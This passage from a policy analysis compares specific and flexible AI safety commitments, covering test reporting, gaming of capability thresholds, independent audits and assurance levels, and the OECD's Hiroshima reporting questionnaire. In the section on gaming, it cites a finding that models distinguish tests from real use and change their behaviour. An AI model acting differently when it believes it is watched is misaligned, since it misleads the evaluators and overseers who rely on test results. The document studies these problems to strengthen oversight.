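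Individual tests scored lower than that combined figure. Each company's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic, and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind. None of the companies gave a sample question, fully explained how testers drew out the model's ability, or stated what results would have overturned its conclusions.

The o3 report shows why such details matter. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of a virology test in which each question had one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's designer, SecureBio, later ran a harder version in which models had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier format had probably hidden the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended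 method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI's use of the easier format was not necessarily deliberate.

The companies could not have followed STREAM, since they published these reports before it existed. Reed and colleagues also picked unusually detailed reports, so the average at the time was probably lower. Their results describe 2025, and they had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

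### Tests that go out of date

The earlier objections to detail also apply to measurable thresholds. A fixed limit on computing power missed reasoning models, and Anthropic's models outgrew its quick biology tests. The virology test shows that a threshold can also fail when models reach the ceiling of an easy test, because the threshold then no longer separates a dangerous model from a safer one.

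Campos and colleagues' scheme offers a partial answer because it separates the risk tolerance from the test. A company can replace a test that is no longer useful, keep its tolerance at 1%, and explain why the new threshold corresponds to the same level of risk. They also recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to release. Readers can then see what changed, although it is still hard to work out what a new test score means in the real world.

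Precise thresholds also need a rule for uncertain results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. If testers repeated the test with similar questions, they could expect scores between 74% and 89%. By the same reasoning, a model that scored 57% on the hacking test could plausibly have a true score between about 47% and 66%. A company with a threshold of 60% would be tempted to report that the model was below the threshold. It could remove that temptation by committing in advance to use the top of the range.

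### Gaming the measure

A more serious objection is that companies will try to improve the number instead of reducing the danger. This is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A company that wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities can get one by giving the model few tools or little time, or by testing it only with its safeguards switched on. It can also raise its score on a test of those safeguards by training its filters on attacks that it knows are in the test.

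A company can also choose a measure that has little to do with the harm, or pick the pass mark after seeing the result. xAI, for example, uses a model's rate of lying on one honesty test as a threshold. An average can hide failures too. *MERCI Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to document language models for high-stakes uses, describes a system that scored 0.92 overall but would have failed on two dimensions if each had required at least 0.80. The developers had not set these minimums in advance, which they report as a shortcoming because their own method requires it.

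A company could follow its testing procedure exactly and still get a misleading score. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing. The STREAM reporting standard is vulnerable to this because a company could earn every point by describing a bad test fully and honestly.

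Advocates propose several remedies. Companies can register their thresholds before testing and use more than one measure. ISED recommends that impartial outsiders keep part of each test secret so that developers cannot train on it. Campos and colleagues would require testers to try as hard as real attackers to draw out dangerous abilities, and would have independent experts check the method. McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions, such as whether a card describes how the test was developed, with specific ones about what experience the test's question writers had and whether anyone independent reviewed the answers.

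These remedies make gaming harder but don't prevent it, which is a good reason not to let a single score decide whether a model is safe. But the objection does little to support vaguer wording, because a company that promises to test "as appropriate" has no need to game anything. To manipulate a specific test, a company has to leave out tools or choose a favourable format, and an auditor with the test logs could find out. The objection is also much weaker against commitments that are specific but not numerical, such as a deadline or a named person who must approve a release.

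### Smaller developers

Detailed testing costs money. In one of STREAM's sample answers, a company compares its model with fifteen experts, who earn $200 an hour to take a test lasting up to eight hours. Their pay for that one test comes to as much as $24,000 before bonuses. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a small developer might decide to make no commitments at all.

The usual reply is to ask less of companies whose models pose less risk. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. Under STREAM, a developer whose model is not at the frontier can skip the human comparison if it explains why, and show instead that a more capable frontier model scored higher on the same test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that as frontier models improve, a small developer's model can become dangerous in absolute terms and still look safe by comparison.

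Writing the report should take much less work than running the tests. McCaslin and colleagues found that they could answer many of their criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a template, but they were judging their own standard. *EvalCards* (2025) recommends measuring both how much work such reports take and how well readers understand them, which would be a fairer test of whether the detail is worth the effort.

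### Secrets and confidential annexes

Public reports should leave out details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive, such as a sample question about enhancing a pathogen or a full description of how testers got past a model's safeguards.

A company can put sensitive details in a confidential annex and publish the rest. Under STREAM, it loses no points if it blacks out the dangerous parts of a sample question, or if it gives sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement about them in the model card. ISED similarly recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer.

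Companies could also abuse confidentiality by calling information dangerous when it is merely embarrassing. Vishwarupe and colleagues address this in their proposal for research papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Authors would publish their evidence by default, but show it to confidential reviewers instead if they considered publication dangerous. The reviewers could decide that the evidence was not sensitive enough to justify secrecy.

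If even confidential review were impossible, the authors would have to weaken their claim. They could mention the result as context but could not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release. If the same rule applied to system cards, a company could keep its secrets, but it could not use evidence that no outsider had seen to argue that its model was safe.

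## The case for independent review of flexible commitments

Anthropic cannot yet say which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic concedes the main weakness of this flexible wording, which is that two parties may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. In the long run that might mean regulation, and until then auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments voluntarily.

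Supporters of independent review start from the same problem and propose that a competent outsider judge what the company's staff did. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the October 2024 version of the policy, argued along these lines. The writer accepted that exact safeguards are hard to work out in advance, but thought this made the procedure for reaching decisions very important. In the writer's view, Anthropic's procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and strong third-party auditing would have been more ambitious.

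Some people who favour flexible frameworks or specific commitments also support outside audits. Ball and two SaferAI researchers are co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, although the paper notes that not all its co-authors endorse every claim.

### Who reviews the company, and with what evidence

Homewood and colleagues explain step by step how a compliance review could work. They compare six kinds of reviewer, each with gaps in expertise or experience. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and of handling clients' confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the technology well but had never carried out a compliance review when the paper was written. Security firms can find weaknesses in computer systems but have less experience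 of how companies make decisions. Specialist AI auditors mostly work for companies that use AI rather than build it. Consulting firms rarely offer compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviewing staff but usually lack the technical expertise.

An accounting firm could therefore supply the method and subcontract to an evaluation organization that understands the tests. But when several organizations share the work, it can be unclear who is responsible for a mistaken conclusion.

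Homewood and colleagues list four kinds of evidence, each of which helps a reviewer check something different. If a company promised to test a model for biological risk before release, structural sources, such as the organization chart and board minutes, would show who was responsible for the tests, but not whether they took place. Procedural sources, such as the test report and the email approving the release, would show that somebody followed the steps. For operational sources, the reviewer might interview the testers, sit in on a meeting or watch staff go through the whole process, which could show how seriously they followed the steps. Technical sources, including system logs and the model itself, would let the reviewer check the dates and rerun a test. The logs might show, for example, that the team stopped halfway through a round of tests that the report described as complete.

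Deeper access also gives more people a chance to leak or steal information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by recording which files a reviewer opens, limiting each reviewer to part of the material, and keeping the most sensitive documents on site.

### Three ways to check a promise

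In the simplest method, the reviewer takes the framework as written and marks each commitment as met, partly met or not met. This takes little effort, and outsiders can match every grade to a sentence in the public framework. When a commitment is vague, though, the grade depends mostly on how the reviewer reads it.

Audit controls should produce more consistent results. The company, or a firm it hires, first turns each commitment into an objective, which is an outcome that must hold, and then lists procedures for achieving it, called controls. One mock objective from Homewood and colleagues is that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) stays accurate after release. Their controls for it include naming two staff members to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of the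 controls and reports any that staff did not carry out.

Controls let a company keep its public wording open while its staff work to a detailed checklist. If a better test becomes available, the company can change the control without changing the framework. But the public usually can't see the checklist, and the company helps decide how demanding it is. Another of the mock controls requires only that the company maintain a protocol for escalating incidents, so a company could pass by keeping a document that nobody uses.

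A reviewer can also rate how mature a company's processes are. Homewood and colleagues apply a five-level scale to a promise to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds:

- At level 1, the company does little or no forecasting.
- At level 2, it has a documented process and repeats it, for example every quarter.
- At level 3, it follows a fully described process consistently, and managers use the forecasts in their decisions.
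- At level 4, it also tracks how accurate its forecasts are and regularly takes outside feedback.
- At level 5, its forecasts are consistently as good as those of the best human forecasters.

The company chooses a target in advance, often level 3, and complies if it reaches that level. This method suits work that staff can do well or badly, rather than simply do or skip, and it shows them what to improve. But it takes a lot of effort to set up. Homewood and colleagues think it is probably more than a compliance review needs, because the company has to define five levels when only one decides compliance.

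### Turning "may" into a commitment

None of these methods would work on a clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply with this clause whether it consulted nobody or consulted ten experts and ignored them all. A reviewer who tried to turn the clause into controls would have nothing to test, because it does not require any particular outcome. With a vague word such as "sufficient", the reviewer would at least have something to judge.

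Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that state when the company will consult experts. They do not draft one, but a company using the hacking test from the earlier cyberattack example, where the threshold is 60%, could write: "If a model scores 50% or more on our hacking test, we will get written opinions from two independent experts before we decide whether it has crossed the threshold, and we will record our response." The 50% trigger is lower than the threshold because outside advice is most useful when the score is close to the threshold.

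Three controls would let a reviewer check this commitment.

| Control | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| The testing team records every new model's score before managers decide whether it has crossed the threshold | A list of all the models the company has trained, the test logs and the date of each decision |
| Two experts who have done no other paid work for the company in the past two years receive the full results and give written opinions | Payment records, the files the company sent, the dated opinions and a conversation with each expert |
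| The person who makes the decision answers the experts' main points in a signed memo | The memo, the minutes of the meeting and an interview with that person |

Without the list of models, a company could avoid the trigger by leaving a model untested. The reviewer should also speak to the experts directly, since they know whether the company gave them everything they asked for. Even so, a company complies if it gets two expert opinions that raise concerns, replies to each point and releases the model anyway. Only an adequacy review would assess whether the replies were good enough.

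Supporters of independent review therefore need some of the detail that advocates of specific commitments want, mainly in procedures, which tend to last longer than tests. The duty to consult, record and reply will still be useful after the hacking test, and the 50% trigger that depends on it, become useless. The company can also still choose its experts and make the final decision.

### How thorough a review could be

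Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a compliance review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation organization | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Use a light set of controls for key commitments | Use a comprehensive set of controls |
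| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish a summary and share detailed results privately |
| Response to breaches | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a wider set of key areas complies |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Companies can mix the versions, but some combinations make little sense. An evaluation organization adds little if it sees only organization charts, and a reviewer can't test detailed controls without records of what staff did.

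Homewood and colleagues think that leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version as their first review. The public would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version. An accounting firm would read documents about how the company intends to govern itself, interpret the vague commitments as best it could, and report a result that the company would not have to publish. The company could then announce that it had been independently reviewed, and customers might well take the announcement as a good sign even if the reviewer had found several breaches.

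In the more ambitious version, the company responds to a breach by publishing the overall result and delaying some of its work. But it chooses in advance which areas count as key, and it could ignore findings it disagrees with.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible, building on the distinction accountants draw between limited and reasonable assurance.

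| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of a model, switch safety filters on and off, and see a few internal documents | "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Staff may not do what the documents describe, and the model may have abilities that only more skilled testing would reveal | $300,000 to $600,000 |
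| AAL-2, moderate | Months. The auditor gets partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of logs, internal safety documents and interviews across departments | "We repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model" | There may be problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
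| AAL-3, high | Years. The auditor gets full access to models, data and staff, and monitors the company continuously | "The company has made no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | The company may have tampered with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | "The company has complied, even allowing for attempts to evade us" | The company may have used a way of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

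The AAL makes a large difference when a commitment is flexible. If a company promises "thorough" testing, an AAL-1 auditor mostly reads the company's explanation of why its tests were thorough. An AAL-2 auditor can repeat some of the tests, look for abilities the tests missed, and ask the testers whether they had enough time. The AAL-2 auditor also checks that the tested model is the one the company has released.

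The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it was the best anyone had done so far. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. This is a low standard, since some other fields would not call such a check an audit, but the paper argues that it is still better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. Their most capable systems are also the newest and so the least understood, and at AAL-2 the audit's conclusion no longer depends mainly on trusting what the company says. In January 2026, the paper estimated that AAL-2 audits could be ready by the middle of the year if people invested in standard methods and ways to protect companies' secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but it said they might become so during 2027 with significant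 investment.

Some of the people behind these recommendations have an interest in more auditing. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes auditing. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but is not trying to be the auditor itself. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That company employs two of the co-authors and has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. Other co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could carry out such audits. None of this makes the levels a bad idea, but the estimates of cost and readiness come from people who want the field to grow. The paper describes its cost figures as very uncertain.

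### Why audit the company as well as the model

An auditor can be right about a model and still give readers the wrong idea about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four ways it can happen:

- A company runs many models at once. The auditor might find that the main product is well controlled and never see an internal version with fewer safeguards.
- Staff change the settings. If they give a model a new tool or loosen a filter, last month's results may no longer apply.
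- Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but still do harm as part of software that lets it carry out long series of actions.
- Security varies within a company. Safeguards on the public service are little help if thieves can copy the model from a poorly guarded research system and run it without them. Thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

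The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Records of computing use could reveal an undisclosed large training run, and interviews could reveal that staff routinely cut corners.

Auditors of voluntary frameworks have another reason to look at the whole company, because many commitments concern what people do. If a company promises that its safety committee will see test results before release, auditors cannot check this by testing the model.

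### Vague promises and missing criteria

Homewood and colleagues concede that a review can become a box-ticking exercise if the commitments are so vague that they cover almost any behaviour. They suggest using if-then commitments, and having reviewers list every commitment the company needs to make more precise and say when they lack the information to decide whether the company complied. This list would help outsiders by showing which promises nobody can check. But the public would not see it in the minimalist or more ambitious versions of a review.

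*Frontier AI Auditing* would give auditors more freedom to choose their own tests and measures. They would judge the company against the law and good industry practice as well as its own framework, so a company could no longer pass simply by promising very little. But auditors need to know what good practice is, and the paper acknowledges that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Auditors who have to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk must set much of the standard themselves.

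Independent review therefore still requires a choice between rules and principles, because even if the company leaves its own wording open, someone has to decide how detailed the auditor's criteria should be. According to the paper, auditors tick boxes and miss real risks when audit standards are too rigid, but companies can shop around for a favourable opinion when the standards are too flexible. The paper recommends keeping the general goals stable and changing the methods with the technology. It also suggests that auditors register their questions and measures of success before they see any results.

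Researchers could test how well this works by giving several auditors the same evidence and comparing their conclusions. The paper recommends that funders pay someone to track measures of audit quality, including this kind of agreement, but it reports no results. If auditors often disagreed, a finding of compliance would depend mainly on which auditor the company had hired.

### Lenient reviewers

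Even an honest reviewer can wrongly clear a company. Suppose a company has 40 controls, staff have neglected 4 of them, and the reviewer tests 10 at random. The reviewer has about a 30% chance of missing all 4. Testing 20 controls would cut that chance to about 5%, but would take roughly twice the work.

Reviewers may also have a financial reason to be lenient, since they want to keep large clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Homewood and colleagues reply that companies usually want a respected auditor, which gives auditors a reason to protect their reputations. They also advise companies to choose a reviewer that sells them no other services, such as model evaluations. This advice is in some tension with their suggestion to bring in evaluation organizations,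 because those that know a company's models best may be the ones it already pays to test them.

The auditing paper calls for stricter safeguards. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and their payment should not depend on the result. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees typically counts as a threat to its independence. That limit is hard to apply in an industry with so few companies. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that AI may need a higher limit. It favors payment arrangements that do not make auditors depend on the companies they audit, and calls for progress on these by the end of 2026. It also proposes a non-profit body to inspect the auditors, similar to the board that the US created for accountants after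 Enron. The government would have final approval of the new body's standards.

There may also be too few people qualified to do audits, a problem Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) raised when the paper came out. Many experts hold shares in AI companies or have recently worked for them. The paper suggests that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks on an audit without leading it.

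Reviewers can also wrongly accuse a company of breaking its commitments. The paper therefore proposes letting companies correct factual errors in a draft report. Auditors would record a company's objections so that the company could not quietly negotiate a better result.

### Staff who hold back

Reviewers need employees to tell them what the documents leave out, and employees may have good reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, and worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Staff may also gain financially when the company releases a model or rises in value. A review that shows the company knew of a danger and did nothing could also help someone later prove negligence.

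The remedies Homewood and colleagues propose include anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection, and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, which could backfire. They cite a study that found employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share the rewards. A compliance bonus for a whole team would give its members a shared reason to hide a breach.

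Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2024 procedure, that officer also helped make the main decisions, so an employee who disagreed with one might have hesitated to use the channel. In February 2026, Anthropic added more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. A reader commenting online on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* suggested that the company show its reporting policy to an external auditor, who would publish an opinion on it. An auditor could also ask staff in confidence whether they would feel safe using the channels.

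A reviewer with the test logs can discover that a team skipped a test even if nobody mentions it. The logs are much less help in detecting informal pressure, such as a manager urging the team to finish early.

### Compliance with a weak framework

A company could pass a thorough and honest compliance review every year and still be dangerous. If the company in the cyberattack example lowered its control threshold, a compliance reviewer would check the safeguards only against the new figure. Stelling and colleagues found this limit in the Anthropic framework they assessed in 2025, which made one of the stronger promises of outside review. It provided for roughly annual third-party reviews, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

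Homewood and colleagues respond by leaving adequacy to a separate review. That is reasonable as long as companies describe the results accurately. A compliance review is still useful, because even an excellent framework has no effect if staff ignore it, but a company should not present a finding of compliance as evidence that its models are safe.

Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports comes closer to an adequacy review, because the company uses those reports to argue that its models' benefits justify their risks. As Williams and Freund explain, version 3.0 of the policy requires such a review if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". This is a real if-then commitment, but it is hard to trigger. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic links "highly capable" to models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive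 cost, or that probably help to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also decides how much redaction is significant. Under the version 3.0 rule, the company could release a dangerous model that is less capable than that without having to get an outside review of its case for release.

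## Whether flexibility increases participation and what it costs readers

Outside reviewers can only check companies that agree to take part, and defenders of flexible frameworks argue that strict terms would keep many from joining. The HAIP reporting framework, the G7 questionnaire run by the OECD, is the best available test of that claim. Its first version let companies decide almost entirely how to answer, and the OECD replaced it in 2026 with a more structured one.

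### The first questionnaire

The OECD opened the framework in February 2025. The original form, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from testing and security to labelling AI-generated content. It set no page limit or format for answers. An organization could describe one model, its practices as a whole, or a mix of both.

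Some of the questions made it easy to say little. One asked whether the organization used metrics to evaluate risk, whether a diverse set of people could report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewarded those who did. A company could answer only the part about metrics, and readers would not know whether the answer to the other parts was no. Another asked whether the organization disclosed the sources of its training data "as appropriate", which left the organization to decide what was appropriate.

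According to the OECD's FAQ for its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organization is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of its report. The OECD can remove an organization that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report, though someone else would probably have to discover the problem first.

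### Who took part

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed study of the first cycle, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two US research organizations. The researchers read the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for major developers and deployers. They found survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers may not represent the industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out.

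The 24 reporting organizations were varied. Nine were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, but three had fewer than ten. The group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, several telecoms operators and a South Korean preparatory school.

A form written only for companies that train frontier models would have excluded many of the organizations that reported. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Data Privacy and AI, a small German consultancy, described the advice it gives to clients. Neither would have had much to report if the OECD had required every organization to provide a model's test scores.

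The public learns very little about severe risks from their participation, however. Meta and xAI, which both develop frontier models, did not report in the first cycle. For someone worried about AI-assisted weapons, a report from either would be more useful than several from consultancies. The number of participants shows how widely a scheme has spread, which is a reasonable goal for the OECD, but it is a poor measure of how much of the danger the reports cover.

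### What readers could not compare

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and half had 17 pages or fewer. Microsoft's was the longest, according to the list of submissions published with Bogen and colleagues' study. Anthropic's was 10 pages, less than half the length of the report from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with under ten employees. Anthropic publishes far more about its models elsewhere, so the length of its report doesn't measure its openness, but someone who read only these reports could easily conclude that it is less open than MGOIT.

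About a third of the organizations used links extensively, some to add detail and others in place of an answer. Linking saves the organization work, but a linked page can change after the report is published, so later readers may not be able to tell what the organization claimed when it submitted the report.

The organizations also had different ideas of what they were supposed to describe. Thirteen wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Eight wrote mostly as developers, six wrote mostly as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. If one company describes how it tests a single model and another describes its general testing policy, a customer cannot tell which tests more thoroughly.

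Bogen and colleagues also found that most organizations did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. The organizations gave few numbers, too. They described their red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores showing how well it worked. A company that writes "we conduct red teaming" might do it before every release or might have tried it once. Without a date, a scope or a result, an auditor would have almost nothing to check.

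Some leading model developers gave less detail than they could have. They relied heavily on documents they had already published, such as system cards, and were vague about how their policies work in practice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that an open form lets companies under intense public scrutiny manage what readers see. Smaller developers often gave detailed answers about testing but said little about governance, perhaps because they had few formal procedures to describe.

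The wording of the questions was also partly to blame. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully by saying it has a policy. On privacy, for example, organizations tended to say they had policies without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data.

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its analysis of the first 20 reports. In a summary of that analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, it identified some broad patterns. For example, larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole, and developers of highly capable models used thresholds to trigger extra safeguards. But the OECD also found that the reports were sometimes hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed the wide variation partly to the unstructured form.

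### How open questions can discourage companies

There is good evidence that an open form makes companies' reports harder to compare. An open form is also usually said to attract more companies, but there are reasons to doubt this.

People told Bogen and colleagues that the form's flexibility could discourage companies that might otherwise report, because deciding what to include and how to measure and present it takes time. Small firms in particular may not have the staff or policy knowledge to do this. The study doesn't measure this effect or name any company that stayed away because of it, so the evidence is weaker than a count of companies that dropped out.

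The explanation is plausible, though, and it fits Kaplow's point that whoever applies a principle must first work out what it requires. The OECD saved itself some drafting by leaving its questions open, but each respondent then had to work out separately what they meant. Companies asked whether to write about particular models or the whole company, and whether to answer as a developer or a deployer. The OECD could have settled both points once for everyone.

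According to the OECD, organizations that had completed the form similarly suggested that structured answers and separate tracks for developers, deployers and research bodies would make it easier to take part and make reports easier to compare. If they are right, these changes would help both companies and readers.

Comparability could also affect which companies join. A company with strong safety practices gains little reputation from a report if readers cannot tell that its practices are better than a competitor's. A company with weak practices has an interest in reports that are hard to compare, and Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist comparisons that would expose gaps. A stricter form could therefore attract some companies and drive away others, and readers could not detect this from the number of reports alone.

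Fewer than half of the seventeen organizations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report. They had an unusually good chance to learn what the questions meant, so confusion is unlikely to be the main reason the others didn't report. The result suggests that many organizations saw too little benefit in reporting. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could consider good reports when they award contracts or funding, which would give companies a reason to report regardless of how the form is designed.

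### Objections to scoring

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organizations to report, most of them Japanese, and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Their article on the OECD's website, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describes companies writing for five audiences: international bodies, governments, business partners, the public and their own staff. Many companies valued preparing the report, which made departments agree on terms and responsibilities, as much as the finished document.

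The interviewees were unsure how much detail to give, but they also saw an advantage in the ambiguity, because the broad definition of "advanced AI systems" had let in organizations that worked with small or openly available language models. The researchers concluded that too much flexibility makes reports harder to compare, while too much standardization might discourage companies from taking part.

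Several participants strongly objected to a draft scoring system that the researchers presented at the meeting. They thought rankings would distort incentives, discourage participation and lead companies to write their reports to score well. According to the OECD's summary, rankings could also penalize honesty.

When nobody verifies safety reports, scoring them can penalise candour. Suppose one company admits that it has tested only half its models for a certain risk, and another writes that it has "a comprehensive testing programme". A careless scoring system could give the second company more points, even though it disclosed less. A scoring system can avoid this by rewarding disclosure, as the STREAM standard does.

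But some of the people who objected may have had reports that would have been scored, and companies have an interest in avoiding an unfavourable comparison. The interviews also covered only organizations that had already chosen to report, so they can show what those organizations liked about the form, but not why others did not report or whether a published score would have made anyone stop reporting.

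### More structure in 2026

On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and more structured, with a particular focus on small and medium-sized firms. Model developers, application developers and deployers can now concentrate on the questions that suit their role. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organizations report a practice and read how each one does it.

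The OECD expected the additional structure to increase participation. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said the change was meant to encourage smaller firms with fewer resources, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*.

| | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | February 2025 | May 2026 |
| Answers | Almost entirely free text | Tick-boxes and free text on several questions |
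| Different roles | The same 39 questions for everyone | Questions matched to the organization's role |
| Reports published | 25 in 2025 | 35 by the end of November 2026 |
| Reports from Japan | 9 | 8 |
| Reports from France | 0 | 10 |

The total rose by ten, and France accounted for the entire net increase. The combined number of reports from all other countries stayed at 25. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so French organizations may have joined because they were asked to. Japan may have had a similar effect on the first cycle, because it started the Hiroshima process during its presidency and supplied more of the first reports than any other country. The comparison therefore can't show that the new form attracted anyone.

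At least 15 of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025 reported again under version 2.0, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, even though it had only about six months to collect reports. Cohere, a Canadian developer that had signed the Seoul commitments, joined for the first time. This is some evidence against the fear that structure would drive companies away. But the tick-boxes add fairly mild demands, and companies might react very differently if they had to publish test results. The register also does not list each organization's size, so it cannot show whether the new form reached the small firms it was designed for.

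More than 50 organizations promised at the launch to complete the new form, but only about 20 of them appeared in the register six months later. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those missing. Some may be late. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but by November it was accepting them until 15 January 2027.

The new form has already helped readers. From the responses, the OECD's post *Governing agentic AI* could report that 26 of 31 organizations build or deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Of those 26, 20 described specific ways to identify the risks, and only eight described assessments that also covered things like the model's tools, data and connected systems. Because the form asked directly about agents, it is easier to notice when an organization describes no such practice. However,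 nobody has checked the answers, and ticking a box is as easy as writing a vague paragraph.

Structure can also reduce the work of reporting when companies must collect the same information for another purpose. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements covered by EU rules. The match was often loose, but companies that have already prepared evidence for the EU could reuse some of it.

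### Signatures and published reports

The Seoul commitments, like the OECD's scheme, have a gap between pledges and reports. Their loose wording may have helped to attract signatures, but by METR's count, only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, the main thing they promised, by December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

Even the frameworks that appeared on time left readers unsure what companies would do. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the policy researcher Lisa Soder complained at the Paris summit in February 2025 that the documents were full of phrases such as "we may decide". Sara Hooker, then Cohere's vice president of research, said her company had focused on privacy, security and data while others wrote about long-term risks. She wished policymakers luck in reconciling the responses,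 and saw some value in the HAIP framework's standard questions.

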